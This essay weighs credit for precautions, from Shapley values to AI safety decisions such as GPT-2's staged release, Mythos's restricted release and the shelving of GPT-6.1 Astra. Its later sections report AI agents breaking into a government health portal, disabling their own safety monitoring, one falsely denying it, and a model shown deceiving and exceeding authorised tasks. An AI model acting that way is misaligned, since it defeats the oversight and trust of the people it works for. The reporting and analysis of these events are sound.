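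The risk calculation gives a similar answer. If each safeguard has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the risk is 5.45 per cent with both and 9.5 per cent with only one, so removing one adds about four percentage points instead of zero. A second safeguard that looks redundant can be worth paying for if nobody is sure the first will work.

If Molina and Rowland had not discovered that CFCs could destroy ozone, someone else probably would have within a few years. By 1974 Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were already studying how chlorine from rocket exhaust could destroy ozone, and they might have made the connection themselves. On a strict counterfactual test, Molina and Rowland only started the argument somewhat earlier. Most people would give them more credit because they actually made the discovery.

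The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the whole effect among everyone who contributed. Each safeguard's share is the average amount by which it reduces the risk when added, taken over every possible order of adding the safeguards. If two safeguards are interchangeable, the first one added cuts the risk by 45 points and the second cuts it no further. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets credit for 22.5 points.

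Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total effect;
- contributors who make the same difference in every combination receive the same share;
- a contributor who never makes a difference receives nothing;
- if two separate problems are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

This settles the arithmetic if people accept the conditions and know what the risk would have been under every combination of safeguards. It also prevents two organisations from each claiming all 45 points, and a critic from concluding that neither achieved anything.

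But the Shapley value doesn't show which safeguard a government should keep. Suppose instead that both safeguards are necessary, so that either one alone leaves the risk at 50 per cent. The Shapley value again gives each 22.5 points, because each lowers the risk by 45 points when added second and by nothing when added first. Removing one of these would add 45 points to the risk, while removing one of the interchangeable safeguards would add none. A government with money for only one safeguard should base its choice on those differences rather than on the Shapley shares.

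The division of credit also depends on who counts as a contributor. If one of the interchangeable safeguards needs two people, and we count them separately, each receives 7.5 points and the other safeguard receives 30. The pair's total falls from 22.5 points to 15, although their work is the same. In the cricket example, the Shapley value gives the wall as much credit as the catcher, which few people would accept.

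Credit for the ozone case would be much harder to divide. The chemists gave the warning in 1974, Farman's team found the hole, Susan Solomon and others explained the cloud reactions, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN environment programme, pushed governments towards a treaty. Several of these contributions depended on each other. The discovery of the hole made the 1974 warning urgent, and the warning gave scientists a likely cause for the hole. Nobody has reliable estimates of what would have happened with only some of these people, so any exact shares would be invented.

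The same difficulty applies to the Soviet arsenal. If Russian guards and American aid would each have been enough to keep the warheads safe, the Shapley value would give them equal credit. But the guards had brought the tactical weapons home before most of the American equipment arrived, so the guards protected those weapons and the aid was at most a backup. In 1991 Nunn and Lugar could not know whether the guards would keep the weapons safe, and the value of paying for a backup depended on the chance that they would fail.

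## Credit for AI safety work so far

An AI company faces the same uncertainty as Nunn and Lugar when it withholds a finished model from the public because people might misuse it or because it behaved badly in tests. The delay can cost the company money and may not prevent any harm.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Decision became public | February 2019 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
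| Stated danger | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Cyberattacks through unknown software flaws | Failure to meet the company's alignment standards |
| What the company withheld | The three larger versions | General access | The whole model |
| For how long | Nearly nine months for the largest | Access still restricted in November 2026 | Shelved, with a successor out in November |

### The staged release of GPT-2

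GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it at first released only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November.

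Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself used milder language, citing concerns about malicious use and calling its decision an experiment.

Because the restriction ended, people could see what happened without it. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of computing. In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no flood of fake news from GPT-2 followed the full release. If the delay had been preventing serious harm, some of it should have appeared once anyone could download the model. This model probably posed little danger, so the delay can't have prevented much.

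OpenAI could not have known that in February, and blaming it for caution only because the harm never came would be outcome bias. The delay also had little downside, and researchers used it to measure the danger. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version 6.91 out of 10 and text from the next largest 6.72, so releasing the last version added little risk. OpenAI correctly predicted that swindlers and propagandists would use language models, but they did so several years later, with much better models.

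Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking headlines. It did get them, and in the same year it set up a profit-making arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Publicity may have been the motive, but the argument is not especially convincing because the company had no product based on GPT-2 to sell.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the company as writing that users could direct the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker with such a tool could break into systems before their makers knew about the flaws.

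Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could fix their software first. It called this Project Glasswing and offered participants $100 million in free use. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models.

The restrictions loosened in stages. About 150 more organisations gained access, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and another programme into three tiers of access, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By November anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, a later model with strong safeguards. Organisations still had to apply for Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model for security and biomedical work,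 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Critics doubted that the first Mythos was unusual. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar work, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the case for restricting Mythos depends on this dispute, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already use one just as good.

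The most careful answer is in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models were equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos.

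There was less evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used other AI scanners, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos could exploit weakly defended systems, but it had not yet tested the model on networks with active monitoring and staff responding to attacks. Its result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos could break into a well-run bank. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer video critics had called alarmist, put the chance that the model's abilities had been overstated at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

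### Flaws reported, fixed and exploited

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

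| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled in five months, but seven out of eight were still unfixed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

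In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". The German writer Patrick Cornelißen compared the two sets of figures in *Glasswing* (2026). VulnCheck had counted flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every repair Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement, though he runs a small flaw-finding service himself.

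VulnCheck's criticism of quality was better supported. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the flaws they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total, and their figure includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers did not intend to fix. In the autumn, curl received another 45 reports from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, assessed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. In one analysis that VulnCheck cited, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

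VulnCheck knows of attackers using two of the 442 published security flaws it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45 per cent. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* puts the share for all published flaws at about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442.

VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a flaw that someone repairs before attackers hear of it never appears in that count, so a low number is consistent with either a successful programme or a pointless one. One of the two exploited flaws let an outsider read the database behind websites built with Ghost, a publishing program, so at least some of the discoveries were useful to criminals.

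Thousands of the flaws remained unpatched for months while rival models became nearly as capable as Anthropic's, and no catastrophic attack followed. Open-source patches therefore can't be the main reason there was no such attack. Glasswing's partners may have repaired the most important software, Anthropic's restrictions may have kept the best tool from criminals, or attackers may always have had enough flaws to exploit. The published counts don't show which explanation is right.

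Between September and November, 1,668 of the 4,613 entries Anthropic added to its ledger were duplicates, probably in many cases because someone else had already found the flaw. Anthropic deserves less credit for discoveries that others were about to make anyway. But if other people were finding the same flaws, attackers could too, so the danger was more real than critics suggest.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

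In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

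Publicity is a less plausible motive here than it was for Mythos. Anthropic had announced a model so capable that it needed careful handling, whereas OpenAI was admitting that a product had failed inspection. OpenAI might still have hoped to look responsible, and it may have lost little, since a replacement was ready within weeks.

It is harder to judge whether the decision prevented harm. The alignment tests, like the year 2000 clock tests, are direct evidence of a fault but not of how much harm it would have done. Ordinary users might mostly have suffered wasted work and false reports that a job was finished. OpenAI could support a claim of averted harm by publishing both models' results on the same tests. If the later model did much better, the delay would have kept a measurable fault from the public.

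### How the standing of AI warners changed

People warning about AI risk lost ground in the second half of 2025. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared to a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. It set records on some tests, but it had embarrassing bugs, and many users thought it was worse in daily use. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI, or AI that can do whatever people can, was "now effectively proven wrong".

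Both remarks appear in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article published in MIT Technology Review that December and based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had before, and several were relieved. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." None had stopped warning about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that experts who once expected AGI in many decades now mostly expected it within 20 years.

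Sacks and Krishnan drew a large conclusion from one product launch. A disappointing model could count against people who had forecast AGI for 2025 or 2026, but hardly against those who had said it might take 20 years. Russell's answer also has a weakness, because a warning without a date can never be proved wrong. Nuclear-risk advocates differed in the same way. Graham Allison set deadlines and lost bets, while the campaigners for nuclear abolition mostly did neither.

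A year later the dates had moved the other way. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The change rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The update is still a forecast, so it can't show that the earlier ones were right.

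Actual incidents gave the people who had warned about AI more tangible support. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one agent had broken into an Australian government health portal, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In two later cases agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

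Nuclear-risk advocates had to argue from a few old false alarms, many of which governments had kept secret for years. People who warn about AI can cite a growing list of recent failures, some published by the company responsible. These failures show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and hide it, as safety researchers had predicted. The harm so far has been small, and these cases aren't enough to estimate how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

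Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, and wrote an article complaining that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) retracts the article unusually completely, calling it "extremely, extremely obvious" that this was a mistake. People he had met at the conference went on to found research fields and shape leading AI systems. Matthews now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, so he isn't a neutral judge.

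Matthews gives credit for being right about how important AI would become. In the replies to his essay, a reader named Henry accepted that point and asked what the safety work had achieved. Henry couldn't name any breakthrough by the leading safety organisations and suspected that companies would have done most of the useful work anyway, because customers want reliable products. Another reader answered that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a fair defence of the safety researchers, but it also means they can't yet claim to have averted a catastrophe.

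### Gary Marcus on warnings that backfired

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, but he thinks the people who warned most loudly about AI have made the danger worse. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that they hoped to slow AI down, but repeated the industry's claim that AGI was only a few years away. In Marcus's view, this was free advertising from people who seemed independent, and it led investors to give the companies more money and officials to believe that the technology was vital to the nation.

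Marcus sees the result in a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for drones that attack without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which signed what Marcus calls a weak contract. Marcus fears that governments will use unreliable AI in war, that talk of doom hides present harms such as fraud and faked pornography, and that people will ignore the warning when real AGI arrives.

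If Marcus is right, the warnings were close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believed that powerful AI was near paid to build it and so brought it nearer. Some people in the safety movement share this worry. One reader of Matthews's essay suggested that early safety advocates may have made the race begin sooner by exciting the future leaders of AI companies and helping OpenAI get started.

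One problem with the argument is that much of this might have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT attracted huge numbers of users because it was useful, and investors would have noticed that anyway. It is also unclear whether the warnings persuaded the Trump administration, since Sacks and Krishnan publicly rejected them. Hegseth may simply have wanted capable software. The warnings more plausibly influenced the earlier founding of AI companies, because a few people made those decisions and some of them have said their fears were a motive.

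Later events have also weakened Marcus's case against short timelines. In a passage from summer 2025 that he reprints, Marcus wrote that he could hardly find a domain in which language models acted without human help, and that he saw no evidence they could outcompete technologists except at menial work. Less than a year later, according to Epoch AI, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The model had also completed both of the AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Marcus may still be right that exaggeration helped the companies, but some of what he called exaggeration was an accurate forecast of the technology's progress.

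### Sean Lawson and the comparison with Y2K

Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cybersecurity, objects to the form of the warnings. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet or power. The companies reportedly expected it within 6 to 12 months and were hurrying to educate members of Congress.

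Lawson argues that American cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years. In it, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario itself is frightening enough to make it act sooner. Journalists then treat the worry of serious people as evidence of the threat. In 1996 the research organisation RAND published an exercise in which Iran devastated its neighbours and the United States with cyberattacks. Lawson observes that in the current war between the United States and Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. He accepts that planning is useful, but argues that such scenarios also serve as marketing, tend to favour policies that benefit whoever tells the story, and often backfire.

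The history is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a cyber catastrophe inevitable. Like John Mueller's list of failed nuclear predictions, it is weaker evidence about what happens when conditions change. The earlier scenarios mostly assumed skilled attackers working for governments, whereas the new fear is that AI will give similar skills to many more people. One of Lawson's own examples also supports the other side, because it shows that a frightening story can sometimes move a leader in a useful direction. President Reagan said that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped change his views on the subject.

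The companies' reported forecast at least has a deadline. If October 2027 passes without such an attack, Lawson will have a stronger case, unless the companies can identify specific attacks that their precautions stopped.

Other sceptics prefer to compare fears about AI with those about Y2K, as Smith (2026) does in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. The comparison works as a dismissal only for people who believe Y2K was a false alarm, while for those who think the repairs prevented real trouble, it is an argument for AI safety work. It is inexact in either case, because programmers in 1999 knew the date, the fault and the remedy, whereas there is no agreed remedy for an AI system that is more capable than its makers and pursues the wrong goals.

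AI safety advocates were accused of crying wolf before any of these incidents. In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said they had this problem because new systems kept coming out and the world hadn't ended. Few prominent people who warned about AI had predicted that it would end by then. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043. Some of the confusion arose because critics took calls to regulate models above a certain size as predictions that those models would be catastrophic. Research on weather warnings suggests that people may forgive a few false alarms, but it may not apply to AI, because people can check a storm forecast within days.

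### Why people read the warnings as marketing

Unlike the university chemists who warned about the ozone layer and whom manufacturers attacked, many of the people who warn about AI work for the companies that build it. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls such warnings "criti-hype", criticism that advertises the power of the thing criticised. His examples include a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, who gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. Jones complains that neither gave evidence and that journalists repeated the number without asking for any. He suspects that companies want to impress investors before selling shares, or to get regulations that would burden smaller rivals.

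Jones wrote the article for Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against harms from AI. He thinks the risk that AI will help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure is "very real", and that exaggerating the danger makes people less likely to believe in it.

His suspicion is reasonable, but it proves less than he supposes, because a company that sincerely feared its product might issue the same warning as one that wanted attention. The warning alone therefore reveals little about either the motive or the danger. A sacrifice by the speaker is better evidence of sincerity. Someone who resigns loses a salary, and a company that shelves a finished model loses sales. Glasswing is harder to interpret, because Anthropic gave up immediate revenue while introducing its model to some of the largest customers in the world.

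A sincere estimate can also be wrong. Hubinger may believe his 10 per cent figure and still be far too high or too low, as Allison may have been about nuclear terrorism. Independent tests can replace trust for claims about what a model can do today, as Epoch's review and the AI Security Institute's tests did for part of the argument over Mythos. No comparable test exists for an estimate of the probability of extinction.

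### Safety methods that became product features

Some AI safety work has received plenty of praise under another name. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
3. The first model is trained to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

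The researchers wanted a way to give AI systems goals that match what people want. In 2022 OpenAI applied their method to language models. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new models produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

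Most users know the result as a helpful chatbot, and few would think of it as a safety measure. The inventors' original purpose has largely been forgotten, in the way Merton described for successful ideas in scholarship. The measured fall in toxic answers is a real but modest contribution compared with the dangers the researchers had in mind.

The commercial success also makes the contribution harder to assess. Companies had strong reasons to develop something similar, so the researchers may only have made it available sooner. By making language models useful, the method may also have sped up the race that worries Marcus. Christiano later defended the work against this objection, arguing among other things that it had a limited effect on the pace of AI, though there is no way to test this directly.

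### Claims of averted harm that have evidence

Software repairs are the best-documented achievement. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Another repaired flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, could have let an attacker forge the certificate that makes a fake bank website look genuine. These flaws were real, and the repairs removed them, but nobody knows whether criminals would have found them first.

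Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The criminals had already taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so a loss was likely. This is the clearest case of averted harm in the company's account, but it is small and depends on Anthropic's word, and an ordinary fraud check might also have caught the transfer.

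Researchers can test some safety methods by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In one experiment, discussed in the replies to Matthews, teams tried to discover a hidden objective that the experimenters had trained into a model. The team that could only exchange messages with the model failed, while teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded. Henry compared the exercise to killing cancer cells in a dish. The comparison is fair, since an artificial fault may be easier to find than a natural one, but medical researchers still find experiments in dishes useful.

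There is much less evidence that withholding Mythos prevented any particular attack, and almost none that withholding GPT-2 prevented anything serious. There is no evidence yet that AI safety work has prevented a catastrophe, although that work may have made one less likely.

### What AI safety writers propose

AI safety writers have worried about their credibility for years. After prominent scientists and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, some advocates feared this success had come too early. If AI remained mostly harmless until 2028, they reasoned, the alarm would look silly just as the real danger was approaching, and politicians who had supported them would be embarrassed. The usual advice is to stress uncertainty and present precautions as protection against a possible disaster. Others think such careful language will never move a government, and would rather risk ridicule.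 By their own estimate, advocates who put the chance of doom at 90 per cent have a 10 per cent chance of looking like false prophets.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns that if AI progress disappoints, advocates might be tempted to claim that their forecasts were right and that safety measures held the technology back. The claim would have some basis, since the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies do sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons, but a delay of weeks can't explain a forecast that is wrong by years.

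Forecasters can guard against this excuse by defining their conditions in advance. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition is as open to dispute as Allison's "on the current path" unless the forecasters specify how long a pause would have to last, and how many companies would have to join it, to count as a slowdown. Ideally they would also forecast what would happen with such a slowdown.

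A public record of problems caught would also help prove who found what and when. A company can't publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, but if it waits, critics may doubt that it knew of the flaw. Anthropic deals with this by publishing a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the hash, which proves that the company had written the description by the time the hash appeared.

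Safety teams could record failed model tests and blocked misuse in the same way, but a company can choose which problems to enter. An outside auditor with access to the complete files could check for omissions and record problems the safety team missed.
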